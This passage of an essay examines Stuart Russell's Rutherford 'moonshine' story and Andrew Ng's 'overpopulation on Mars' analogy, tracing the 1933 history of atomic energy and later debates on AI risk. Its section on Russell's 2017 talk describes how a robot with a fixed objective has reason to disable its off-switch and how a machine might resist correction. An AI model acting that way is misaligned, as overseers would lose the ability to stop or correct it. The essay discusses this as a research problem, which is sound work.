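His technical examples are weaker. Fusion researchers can work on containment because they understand the physics of the extremely hot gas they have to contain. In 2015 Russell proposed that machines should learn what people value by watching what they do. A household robot, for example, might learn that coffee is desirable by watching its owner make some in the morning. Researchers could begin work on that immediately with ordinary robots. But Ng doubted that anyone could yet study whether the results would carry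 over to a machine far more capable than its owner, and the moonshine story has no bearing on that question.

### The story since 2019

Russell told the story most fully in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers. He first says that rapid progress does not mean machines are about to overtake people, because several breakthroughs have to happen before then. He then tells the story as evidence that breakthroughs are hard to predict. In his account, Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi Germany, reads the report of Rutherford's speech in *The Times* over breakfast at the Imperial Hotel, goes for a walk and invents the chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". "Essentially solved" is too strong, given that Russell himself had stressed two years earlier that five or six years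 of work came next.

Russell also drew a new moral, that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when humanity's future is at stake. He compared AI researchers who deny that their field will reach its goals to a bus driver who drives towards a cliff as fast as he can while assuring his passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. He added that success was not certain, and was quite unlikely within the next few years, but that preparing for it seemed prudent.

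The bus driver fairly represents someone who works towards human-level AI while promising that it will never come. Russell found such a promise in a 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he drew from the book in October 2019, he compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never publicly taken that view before. By his own account, then, no serious AI researcher had publicly made a denial like Rutherford's when Russell first told that story in 2014. The people he was arguing against then had said that human-level AI would not come for centuries, rather than that it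 would never come.

Russell narrowed that gap when he told the story to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), someone asks Rutherford whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years, and he replies "moonshine". This makes the remark a claim about timing, which is closer to what Brooks and Ng had said.

The testimony also gives Russell's most specific account of what was still missing. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AI that matched people in every relevant respect. He thought such a system would need a consistent internal model of the world and the ability to build new discoveries on earlier ones and to plan and manage its activity over long periods. He wrote that the core ideas for each already existed, but key pieces were missing and nobody could easily predict when researchers would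 find them. He then told the Rutherford story and added that betting against ingenuity was a worse bet than in 1933 because enormous resources were now going into the problem. He cited the investor Ian Hogarth's figure of $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023 to build such systems, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period.

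In December Russell sent the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to the same Senate forum as Ng. Russell repeated almost word for word the conclusion of his July testimony, that it is far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late. But he replaced the Rutherford example with a report that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought general-purpose AI was much closer than they had previously estimated.

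That evidence is slightly at odds with the story it replaced, because if eminent scientists can wrongly rule out a technology, they can also wrongly predict that it will come soon. Russell partly allowed for this by saying it was hard to evaluate claims that such AI was imminent. His case for preparing does not require the optimists to be right, since he thought preparing too early would be a far smaller mistake than preparing too late.

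By 2026 Russell had less need of a story about denial. A profile in Air Mail that August described how few people had listened to him before ChatGPT appeared, and how his warnings had since reached Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The image that made headlines that year was Russian roulette. In February, Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* Russell's warning that the companies' race could end in human extinction. People who play Russian roulette know the risk they are taking, whereas Rutherford, in Russell's telling, did not believe there was any danger.

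## What Rutherford said and what Szilard conceived in 1933

In Russell's story, Rutherford ruled out atomic power and Szilard worked out how to produce it about a day later. Rutherford did make the remark, but reports of it differ on whether he was ruling out atomic power for good. Szilard did think of the chain reaction soon afterwards, but nobody can say exactly how soon, and he knew of no element that would sustain one.

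### The speech at Leicester

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He reviewed a quarter of a century of work on transmutation, the turning of one element into another, which physicists by then did by firing particles at atoms. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces what *The Times* printed the next morning. Rutherford said that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average there would be no gain. He called the method "very poor and inefficient", and said that people who hoped for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" were "talking moonshine".

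Russell's 2014 quotation includes "the merest moonshine", a phrase that is not in that passage. It comes from *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), which *Nature* published five days after the speech. The writer, who signed only as A. F., was summarising and put no quotation marks around the remark, so "merest" may be A. F.'s word rather than Rutherford's. Russell's sentence follows A. F.'s so closely that it almost certainly comes from it, perhaps through a later book.

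That difference is harmless. It matters more that reports differ on whether Rutherford was talking about 1933 or about all time. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the front page of the *New York Times* of 12 September, which limits the claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the much harsher version in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy for commercial use that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". Eve's passage doesn't contain the word "moonshine".

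Some of the reporting was careless. According to a cable from London in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), Rutherford said that the atom could be split into at least 80 constituents. This was probably a muddled reference to the eighty-odd elements then known. Today in Science History gives another wording, in which the energy from breaking down atoms is "a very poor kind of thing". Because only paraphrases and reporters' notes are available, nobody can be sure whether Rutherford said "at present", "ever" or both.

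Other scientists disagreed with him in print straight away. According to Badash and colleagues, the *New York Herald Tribune* of 12 September carried American reactions alongside his denial, under a headline calling an atom-powered world absurd. Three scientists agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. H. H. Sheldon, head of physics at New York University, refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering fundamental principles. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of ultimate success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship".

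### Why protons cost more energy than they released

Rutherford had a particular experiment in mind. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory at Cambridge, built a machine that accelerated protons and fired them at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus broke into two nuclei of helium:

proton + lithium-7 → helium-4 + helium-4 + about 17 MeV

An MeV is a million electron volts, the energy a proton gains when a million volts accelerate it. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, by 1933 Cockcroft and Walton's apparatus could give protons 700,000 electron volts, or 0.7 MeV. Each successful hit therefore released about 24 times the proton's original energy. Newspapers eagerly reported this gain, and one promised "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". Badash and colleagues think irritation with such stories probably provoked the moonshine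 remark.

The newspapers had left out the misses. A nucleus takes up a minute part of its atom, and it repels protons. Most protons lose their energy among the atoms' electrons and stop without ever entering a nucleus. Badash and colleagues, drawing on a lecture that Rutherford gave in 1936, put the proportion that succeeded at one in 100 million. At 0.7 MeV each, the energy spent for one success was

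100,000,000 × 0.7 MeV = 70,000,000 MeV,

and the return was 17 MeV, about one four-millionth of the outlay. To break even, about one proton in 24 would have had to hit. This calculation is generous to the machine, since it ignores all the electricity that never reached the protons.

Higher voltages brought more hits, but each hit still released only 17 MeV, and every proton took more energy to accelerate. Lawrence's better marksmanship would have had to increase the success rate about four million times. Rutherford was right about this method, and physicists have never built a power station that uses it. *Advent calendar #23* compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which also takes far more energy to produce than anyone could get back.

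### What neutrons changed

James Chadwick, another of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge, had identified the neutron in early 1932. Because a neutron has no charge, it needs little energy to enter a nucleus, and even a slow one can get in.

According to A. F.'s account of the speech, Rutherford predicted that neutrons would prove a powerful weapon of research. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, *The Times* mentioned neutrons only briefly and gave the impression that Rutherford preferred protons because a machine could accelerate them.

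He also had good reason not to expect power from neutrons, since physicists had to make them first. They did this by bombarding beryllium with alpha particles, the positively charged helium nuclei that radium gives off, and nearly all of the alpha particles missed. A neutron was an excellent projectile, but producing one took as much wasted effort as before.

Szilard's idea was a reaction that would produce its own neutrons once the experimenter had supplied the first few. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* realizing that he needed an element whose nuclei would split on absorbing one neutron and release two. Those two would split two more nuclei and release four neutrons. After n rounds there would be 2ⁿ neutrons, and after 80 rounds more than 10²⁴, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

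Szilard added that the lump of material must be big enough. Neutrons that reach the surface escape without splitting any atoms. A large lump has less surface for its volume than a small one, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Below a certain size, now called the critical mass, each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and the reaction dies out.

Europhysics News (2011) makes the same distinction, judging Rutherford's remark true of a single reaction but false of a chain of them. Rutherford's conclusion was too broad. His argument applied to protons, and perhaps to any projectile that physicists had to spend energy on individually, but in most of the reported versions his conclusion covered every way of getting power from atoms.

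### One day or several weeks

Russell's interval of less than twenty-four hours is correct only if Szilard had the idea on 12 September, the day *The Times* reported the speech. Szilard was much vaguer about the date. A file of drafts and transcripts among his papers, *England 1933*, contains two accounts. In a draft for a book, dated 1960, he says the idea came to him while he was strolling through London in the autumn of 1933. On a tape recording, he says he read about Rutherford's speech around the time of the British Association's meeting, "which must have been August or September or October 1933". His editors changed this to September when they published the tape in *Reminiscences*. In both versions of the recording, he ponders the remark as he walks around the city, and the idea comes to him as a traffic light changes on Southampton Row. He doesn't say whether he had read the newspaper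 that morning or some weeks before.

The date is well known largely because of Richard Rhodes, whose history of the atomic bomb Russell cited. In *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, Rhodes places Szilard at the kerb on the grey morning of Tuesday 12 September.

The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, says that Szilard left two incompatible accounts. In one, he reads *The Times* and has the idea at once. In the other, he frets over the problem for weeks, in his hotel room and on long walks, until the answer comes to him in early October. Jardine finds October more plausible, particularly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him from attending Rutherford's lecture. If he was too ill to travel to Leicester on Monday, he seems less likely to have been out walking in damp weather on Tuesday. She admits this is surmise.

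The New York Review of Books suggests that Szilard most likely read about the speech in *Nature*. This gives another reason for doubt, though apparently not an intended one, because that issue came out on 16 September and Szilard could not have used it to answer Rutherford on the 12th. But Szilard remembered reading newspapers, and his memory is better evidence on this point than a reviewer's guess.

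Later writers have added details that can't all be right. In Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, Szilard has just come from the lecture, which took place the day before in another city. The American Nuclear Society moves the scene from morning to afternoon. Istvan Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, more cautiously says "one day in September". A physicist's recollection on Web of Stories reverses the order of events. Rutherford spends more than twenty minutes calling believers in nuclear energy fools, and he has Szilard in mind, who already has the idea and patents it out of annoyance. This may be a memory of a later talk, since Szilard was writing to Rutherford by June 1934.

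All of this depends on what Szilard remembered more than a quarter of a century later. The idea probably came to him between one day and about four weeks after Rutherford's speech, and the evidence does not support a more exact date.

### The patent of 1934

Szilard filed his first patent application on the subject on 12 March 1934, so his thinking by then is much better documented. He was still far from a reactor. He could describe the element he needed but did not know which element it was, or whether it existed.

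His favourite candidate was beryllium. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has gone through the resulting patent closely, points out that its main example is not even the doubling reaction of the traffic-light story. It is a relay between two elements:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

The double neutron was a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons bound together. Each round of the relay ends with as many particles as it began with, so the chain could never grow and would at best continue at a steady rate. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed, which would give him the doubling he wanted. But that reaction consumes about 1.7 MeV each time instead of releasing energy.

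Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor, and that a physicist in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the scheme. But he credits Szilard with having already thought through what to do with a chain reaction by the time fission was discovered.

One of Wellerstein's readers, who had spent years on the history of the patent, objected that this was unfair, since Szilard's colleagues had turned him down because they believed atomic energy was impossible. They had not found errors in his application, because they had never read it. Szilard had also listed uranium, the right answer, among his candidates, and had written that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness. The mistake about beryllium was not his, because the published measurements of the time implied that the reaction would release energy.

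Szilard's account supports the objection about beryllium. The calculations depended on the mass of helium, since the remaining beryllium nucleus breaks up into helium, and the published figure for that mass was wrong until the physicist Hans Bethe corrected it. Wellerstein has the stronger argument about uranium. In the application of March 1934, Szilard listed uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy because they emit alpha particles. Many elements that will not sustain a chain reaction also emit alpha particles, so his reason did not single out uranium. He left the passage out of the final patent.

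When Szilard proposed obtaining a large mass of beryllium to see whether it would react, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one, and thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The scheme would not have worked as Szilard described it, but the people who rejected it had probably not looked closely enough to know that.

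Szilard was not quite as alone in this idea as the story suggests. Badash and colleagues believe that only he seriously considered a chain reaction in these years, but they also quote a remark that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau made in 1934, within about a year of Szilard's idea. Landau thought that nuclear energy looked hopeless with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". Like Szilard, he knew of no such reaction.

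### From the idea to a reactor

Chemists found the missing reaction without looking for it. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, and physicists thought this produced elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were repeating such experiments in Berlin, found that one of the products was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They estimated that the split released about 200 MeV, nearly twelve times what Cockcroft and Walton got from lithium, and a slow neutron with almost no energy could trigger it.

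For fission to produce a chain reaction, the splitting nuclei had to release neutrons, and several groups raced to find out whether they did. Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris published first, on 18 March 1939. Fermi's group followed from Columbia University in New York, as did Szilard and Walter Zinn. The experiment of 3 March, after which Szilard went home expecting grief, was a test for these neutrons.

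Szilard's mistaken interest in beryllium had by then proved useful. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, had shown that beryllium gives off neutrons when gamma rays from radium strike it. Because these neutrons are slow, an experimenter who fires them at uranium and detects fast neutrons knows that the fast ones came from the uranium.

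| Date | Event | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| September or October 1933 | Szilard thinks of the chain reaction | 1 day to about 4 weeks |
| March 1934 | Szilard files his first patent application | 6 months |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium | 5 years 3 months |
| March 1939 | Experimenters detect neutrons from fission | 5 years 6 months |
| 2 December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago | 9 years 3 months |

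Russell said in 2017 that a chain reaction followed the idea by five or six years. That interval fits the detection of the neutrons, but a self-sustaining reaction took more than nine years. The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in December 1942, which is true only if the earlier work with beryllium doesn't count as an attempt.

Experts continued to dismiss atomic energy throughout this period. In December 1934 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that Einstein had dashed hopes of it. Niels Bohr, a leading authority on the nucleus, said in January 1936 that "the more our knowledge of nuclear reactions advances the remoter this goal seems". Less than three years later, Hahn and Strassmann found the barium that revealed fission. Badash and colleagues also cite a US government report from January 1939, a month after that discovery, in which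 an official of the National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically".

Bohr's remark is better evidence for Russell's case than Rutherford's, because Rutherford was rejecting a method that never worked, while Bohr was judging the whole prospect of atomic energy. Bohr spoke after several years of research on neutrons, and he thought the trend of that research suggested the goal was getting further away.

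### Wells, Soddy and what Rutherford believed

People wrote about atomic energy and atomic bombs long before anyone knew how to release that energy. Frederick Soddy, who had worked out the nature of radioactivity with Rutherford in Montreal, warned in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. In a 1915 lecture, he estimated that a pound of matter could do the work of 150 tons of dynamite, and argued that people had to learn to live without war before anyone found out how to release this energy.

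H. G. Wells turned such ideas into *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist called Holsten discovers how to tap atomic energy in 1933, through "a wonderful combination of induction, intuition, and luck". A war fought with atomic bombs follows in the 1950s. Wells's choice of 1933 was a lucky guess. Szilard read the book in Berlin in 1932 and was impressed, but he regarded it as fiction and did not start wondering whether such things could happen. It influenced him later, once he had the idea of the chain reaction. He said he knew what his patent would mean because he had read Wells, so he kept it secret.

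In a lecture in April 1914, Rutherford said that controlling radioactive decay, as people did in a recent novel by Wells, did not "at present seem at all promising". His view seems to have varied with his audience and his mood. In 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until mankind was living in peace. In 1922 he assured a worried friend that if atoms could set off a disaster, it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly. Around 1930 he privately told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might some day matter to the country's defence.

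*Advent calendar #23* summarises a paper by the historian of science John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was well aware that neutrons might release nuclear energy, and that his denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. If so, the moonshine remark was a responsible attempt to discourage research Rutherford feared, rather than a misjudgment.

The conversation with Hankey fits this theory, though Badash and colleagues point out that it may have been idle chatter. Rutherford's lecture of January 1936, which *Nature* printed, does not fit it. He told his audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for getting energy from the nucleus, if someone found a cheap way of making them in quantity. A man with a policy of concealment would be unlikely to publish that. More likely, Rutherford meant what he said about protons in 1933, disliked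 newspaper speculation, and kept a more open mind about neutrons than the word "moonshine" suggests.

### How much of the story survives

Russell needed an eminent scientist whose public denial lost its force almost at once, and Rutherford fits. On Jardine's dating, Szilard had thought of the principle on which every reactor and atomic bomb depends by early October 1933 at the latest, three or four weeks after Rutherford's statement. Russell was arguing against people who talk of advanced AI as centuries away, so a gap of a few weeks supports his point as well as a gap of one day.

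Russell added most of the faulty claims as he retold the story. His 2017 figure of "sixteen hours" treats one of Szilard's two accounts as established fact. *Human Compatible* also wrongly describes the problem as "essentially solved", when the solution needed a reaction that nobody had yet found. What Szilard gained that autumn was a reason to look for one.

The meaning of "impossible" also depends on the account. In the *New York Times* version, Rutherford made a true claim about existing means, but in Eve's version he made a false claim about all time. A listener at Leicester could have found the weak point without knowing any secret physics, by asking whether the argument about protons also applied to the neutrons that Rutherford had praised in the same speech.

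## How the two sides answered each other

Ng and Russell appear never to have debated their analogies in public, and there is no sign that Ng responded to the moonshine story. They came closest in December 2023, when both sent statements to the same US Senate forum. By then Ng had stopped talking about Mars, and Russell's statement did not mention Rutherford. Most of the exchange took place through other people, who often reworded Ng's remark and left out his name. Russell's earliest known replies to the remark, from 2016 and 2017, do not name Ng either.

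### The first reactions in 2015

LessWrong's readers reacted within weeks. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, they argued over whether Ng was dismissing the problem, and one reader pointed out that Ng's own Google+ comments on the article had sounded more scornful than the interview. The person who had posted the interview was mainly worried about public relations. Musk and Gates had been getting the subject taken seriously, and the poster thought Ng might push it back a little towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

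The readers also disagreed about how much the debate depended on when advanced AI would arrive. One thought that Ng, LeCun and Bengio, the sceptics he took most seriously, mostly relied on the claim that it was far off. Another replied that MIRI claimed only that nobody could be confident of having enough time, not that advanced AI was close.

One reader compared dangerous AI to a self-driving car that swerves into a crowd to avoid a dog, which implied that the danger was about as far off as self-driving cars. Another objected that every technology causes accidents, and that people kept using fire after it first burnt them, without waiting for proof that it was safe. A third answered that fire doesn't improve itself, and that people on a planet covered in dry forest should demand that proof first. Whether to be cautious then depends on how far an AI accident could spread, which a comparison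 with fire can't settle.

Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge on 15 May 2015, three months after Ng's interview. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) announced the recording, titled *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. According to Chace's *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, which does not mention Mars, Russell addressed the argument that human-level AI would not come soon. He said that ignoring safety for that reason was like driving headlong towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first.

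This is an early version of the bus driver analogy in *Human Compatible* (2019), but here Russell aimed it at Ng. In the book, the driver stands for researchers who say their field will never reach its goal. The analogy fits them because a bus that runs out of petrol never reaches the cliff. It fits Ng less well because he thought the danger was hundreds of years away, which would give the driver plenty of time to turn.

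Russell's undated slides with the same title as the lecture probably come from around that time. In them he answers four objections: that it will never happen, that it is too late to stop, that nobody can control research, and that the worriers are Luddites. The slides don't include "too soon to worry", but a year later Russell had added it to his list, with a separate entry for Mars. He had probably come across the line in the meantime, since Ng had repeated it often.

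### Russell and Sam Harris in 2016

The earliest known version of Russell's Mars rebuttal comes from a talk at a series of events that MIRI held with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* dates the series from 27 May to 17 June 2016. Russell gave the opening keynote, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), so he probably spoke on 27 May, fifteen months after Ng's interview. He said he would address arguments against the need to reorient the field. His slide answered the Mars argument by saying that AI research was more like paying billions to ship everyone to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe".

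The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris took the line to a much larger audience the next month, at a TED conference. TED's page for his talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), shows about 6.2 million views. TED released the video some time after the event, and Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, described it as recent on 7 October.

Harris attributed the line to "one researcher" and quoted it as "Worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the known versions of the line, Ng spoke of killer robots, evil AI or evil superintelligence. "AI safety" is a much broader term that includes the ordinary work of making a program do what its users want, which Ng had not called premature. Anyone who knew the line only from Harris's talk would have thought Ng more careless than he was.

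Harris called the Mars comparison the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it", and said that mentioning the time horizon was "a total non sequitur". He argued that if intelligence is a matter of processing information, and people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build a superintelligence. Nobody knows, he said, how long it will take to learn to do that safely, and fifty years is not very long. He then borrowed Russell's analogy of aliens who announce their arrival decades ahead, rather than the one about Rutherford.

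Harris overstated his case in treating the time horizon as irrelevant. It would be irrelevant only if no length of time could be enough, and he himself assumed that length matters when he called fifty years short. He was also answering people who expected advanced AI in 50 or 100 years, whereas Ng had spoken of hundreds or thousands. Few people would start preparing now if the aliens in Harris's analogy were due in the year 4000.

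Sam Harris did not answer Ng's claim that nobody knew what work to do. He admitted he had no solution "apart from recommending that more of us think about it", and suggested something like a Manhattan Project on how to avoid an arms race and build AI that shares human interests. The physicists of the original Manhattan Project had fission to work with, and Ng could have asked what the staff of the new one would work on first.

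### An answer about useful work

Russell had a better reply to that question, though he did not present it as a reply to Ng. *Provably Beneficial AI*, his talk at a conference in January 2017 (Russell, 2017), repeated the Mars rebuttal in the same words, a few lines below the answer about Rutherford. Later in the talk he conceded that "it's hard to work on control of AGIs" (machines with general intelligence) and advised researchers to begin with something simpler, such as personal assistants, smart homes, or simulated worlds in which disasters could happen without hurting anyone.

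He also described a result about off-switches, which a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable. Russell and his colleagues considered a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of costing the owner 20. If it simply acts, the average result is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

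If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner turns it off whenever the action would do harm, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If the robot is unsure whether an action is good and its owner can tell, the robot serves the owner better by letting the owner stop it. A robot that was sure the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

Researchers could do that work on control without having a superintelligence. A defender of Ng could reply that it is a theorem about an imaginary robot, and that nobody yet knew whether anything like it would hold for a real machine. Russell was aware of this gap, since he planned to start from a simplified formal problem and move the theory "gradually towards reality". But the objection is weaker than Ng's original one, because anyone who makes it accepts that researchers had found something definite to study and questions only whether it would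 be useful.

### Tegmark and Rahtz in 2017

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-wrote the 2014 *Independent* article with Russell, used Ng's line in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* to define the "techno-skeptic" view. Techno-skeptics think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years, so it is silly to worry about it now.

Tegmark's definition combines a forecast with a conclusion, and people can accept one without the other. Someone might expect superhuman AI in three hundred years and still want a few people to work on the control problem, or expect it in thirty and think that nobody could yet do anything useful. The definition leaves out Ng's original point about productive work, but it fits the shorter versions he was using by 2016 well.

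That summer, Matthew Rahtz, a master's student in Zurich and a newcomer to the subject, worried about the attitude that the Mars line expresses. His essay for the newsletter *AI Matters*, *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017), mentions neither Ng nor Mars. He thought AI researchers were coming to see long-term risk as "something of a silly thing to work on". He feared that this would put off recruits in a field that already had too few, and that it might make other researchers so hostile that they would ignore whatever the safety researchers found.

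Rahtz's best evidence of embarrassment among researchers was a story he had read about a conference held that January at Asilomar in California. A postdoctoral researcher had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. This second-hand anecdote can't show how common such embarrassment was. Rahtz also blamed the silliness mainly on the press and on remarks by Musk, Hawking and Gates taken out of context. He did not blame the sceptics' jokes, so his essay is poor evidence that Ng's line did any damage.

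Rahtz agreed with the sceptics that AGI was probably a long way off. He complained that a January 2017 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, had dismissed the existential threat because nobody could see any sign of a revolution in AGI. In his view, the worriers had never said one was imminent, but took the danger so seriously that they wanted to prepare for it even if AGI was far off.

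Rahtz, a student, also came close to reversing Ng's priorities. Ng had said that talk of killer robots distracted people from the issue of jobs. Rahtz had planned to argue that unemployment was the most pressing problem, but his reading persuaded him that automation would be gradual, because the last few percent of reliability take most of the effort. He thought time was better spent on autonomous weapons and on the reputation of safety research.

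### Moving to Mars with nothing to breathe

Russell finally named Ng in print in 2019, in *Human Compatible* and an article he drew from it. In the book, Russell called him a leading expert whose views "carry some weight", and reported that Ng had later "upgraded" the line from Mars to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Russell first gave his general answer, that the time to start depends on how long a solution takes. He also thought the analogy assumed more than distance. It implied that the risk would be easy to manage and that people were very unlikely to try moving billions of humans to Mars at all. This criticism is fair to the one-liners of 2016, but less fair to Ng's remarks of February 2015, in which he hoped that people would settle Mars and imagined them dying there.

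Russell argued that the comparison fails because people are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable, with very little thought about what happens if they succeed. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move all of humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. The 2016 slide had mentioned only breathing.

Russell also set his analogy on Mars but changed almost everything else. In Ng's version, the danger is a side effect of successful settlement and builds up over generations. In Russell's, it is present when the first ship lands and kills within minutes. Ng's settlers could respond once they noticed the crowding, but Russell's passengers have to bring the solution with them. Russell's version better describes a machine that would resist correction from the day it was switched on, while Ng's better describes a danger that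 grows slowly and visibly.

Russell answered another comparison in the book the same way. Some researchers had said that nobody worries about a black hole appearing near the Earth, so nobody should worry about superintelligent AI. Russell asked whether, if most of the world's physicists were trying to make a black hole, people wouldn't want to know if it was safe. In both replies, he took a danger that nobody is working to bring about and imagined that people were.

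The rebuttal therefore depends on the claim that AI research is heading for human-level AI, as a mission heads for Mars. Ng could deny this, because most of the billions spent on AI in 2016 went on products such as speech recognition and search, and he saw no path from these to a machine that could threaten anyone. On his view, companies building such products no more needed a plan for controlling human-level AI than an aircraft maker needs a plan for breathing on Mars. Russell could answer that human-level AI had been the field's declared goal since the 1950s. But the field could have had that goal without getting closer to it, and the analogy is not evidence that it was getting closer.

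A defender of Ng might also argue that companies would have to solve such problems before they could sell their products. No company could run a passenger service to Mars without oxygen, since its first customers would die, and no company could sell a household robot that ignored its owner's wishes. Russell's 2017 slides support this up to a point. He listed "strong economic incentives" for teaching values to ordinary machines among his reasons for optimism, and illustrated the alternative with an imaginary headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's kitten. Companies can survive failures like that one and learn from them, but Russell feared a first failure that nobody could correct.

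The comparison's main weakness is that breathing is well understood. Engineers know that people need oxygen, how much they use, and how to make more. Ng complained that researchers had no such knowledge about dangerous AI. Leaving out the air is negligent only if somebody could have planned for it, so the rebuttal assumes that researchers could plan for dangerous AI, which is what Ng questioned.

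### One person is already too many

Russell's second rebuttal is shorter and appears only in the book. He proposed taking Ng literally. Mars has "a carrying capacity of zero", meaning that its environment can't support even one person, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it. The groups that plan to send a handful of people there "are worrying about overpopulation on Mars", Russell wrote, and this is why they are developing life-support systems.

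This is partly a play on words. Ng meant a crowded planet with polluted air, and an astronaut alone in a desert is not crowded. A life-support system for six people would also do little for a city of ten million, whose problems would come more from politics and waste.

But the joke seriously weakens one of Ng's arguments. In May 2015 he had asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet on which nobody had set foot. Life-support engineers do this as part of their job. They can start before anyone lands because they can already learn a great deal from how human bodies work and what the Martian atmosphere contains. The same would be true of AI only if the control problem arose in some form with the first capable machine and researchers knew enough about that machine in advance.

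A defender of Ng would stress the second condition. Life-support engineers can work because they have a mission to design for, with a set crew size and length of stay, and decades of experience with space stations. On this view, their example shows that safety work begins when there is a design to work from, much as Ng thought. Russell would probably accept the description but draw a different lesson, since he wanted safety to be part of building the machine, as containment is part of fusion research. Ng reportedly changed his example from Mars to Alpha Centauri, which would also have avoided the joke, because nobody is designing life support for a trip there.

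The two rebuttals are compatible, although Mars planners ignore the need for air in one and work hard on supplying it in the other. The careless planners stand for AI researchers, while the careful ones are real. Together, the rebuttals imply that people who build AI should behave more like people who build spacecraft.

In January 2020, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* praised Russell for "neatly dispatching sophisticated arguments with a well-placed metaphor" and quoted his asteroid answer to Ng in full. The blogger was not a neutral judge, since Russell cites the blog in the book. He described Russell's technique as showing that an argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would justify something absurd. The asteroid answer does this by showing that distance alone is no reason to wait. The first Mars rebuttal instead replaces Ng's description of AI research with Russell's,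 and a reader who prefers Ng's has no reason to give it up.

Ng does not seem to have answered either rebuttal. In 2023 he compared the risk to an alien invasion, again choosing a danger that nobody was working to bring about, and Russell's question about the black hole applies almost unchanged. If thousands of well-funded engineers were trying to attract aliens, people would want to know what they planned to do when the aliens came.

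## How far away advanced AI was, and what expert forecasts are worth

Ng and Brooks gave rough estimates that advanced AI was centuries away, but no probabilities. Russell's argument depends on the chance that it will come much sooner than forecasters expect.

That chance can be surprisingly large. Suppose Ng's guess was 300 years, in the sense that he thought advanced AI as likely to arrive before then as after. Suppose also that it waits on a single breakthrough, which has the same chance of happening in every year until it does. This fits his admission that nobody could predict one. The chance that it arrives within 30 years is then

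1 − 2^(−30/300) ≈ 0.067,

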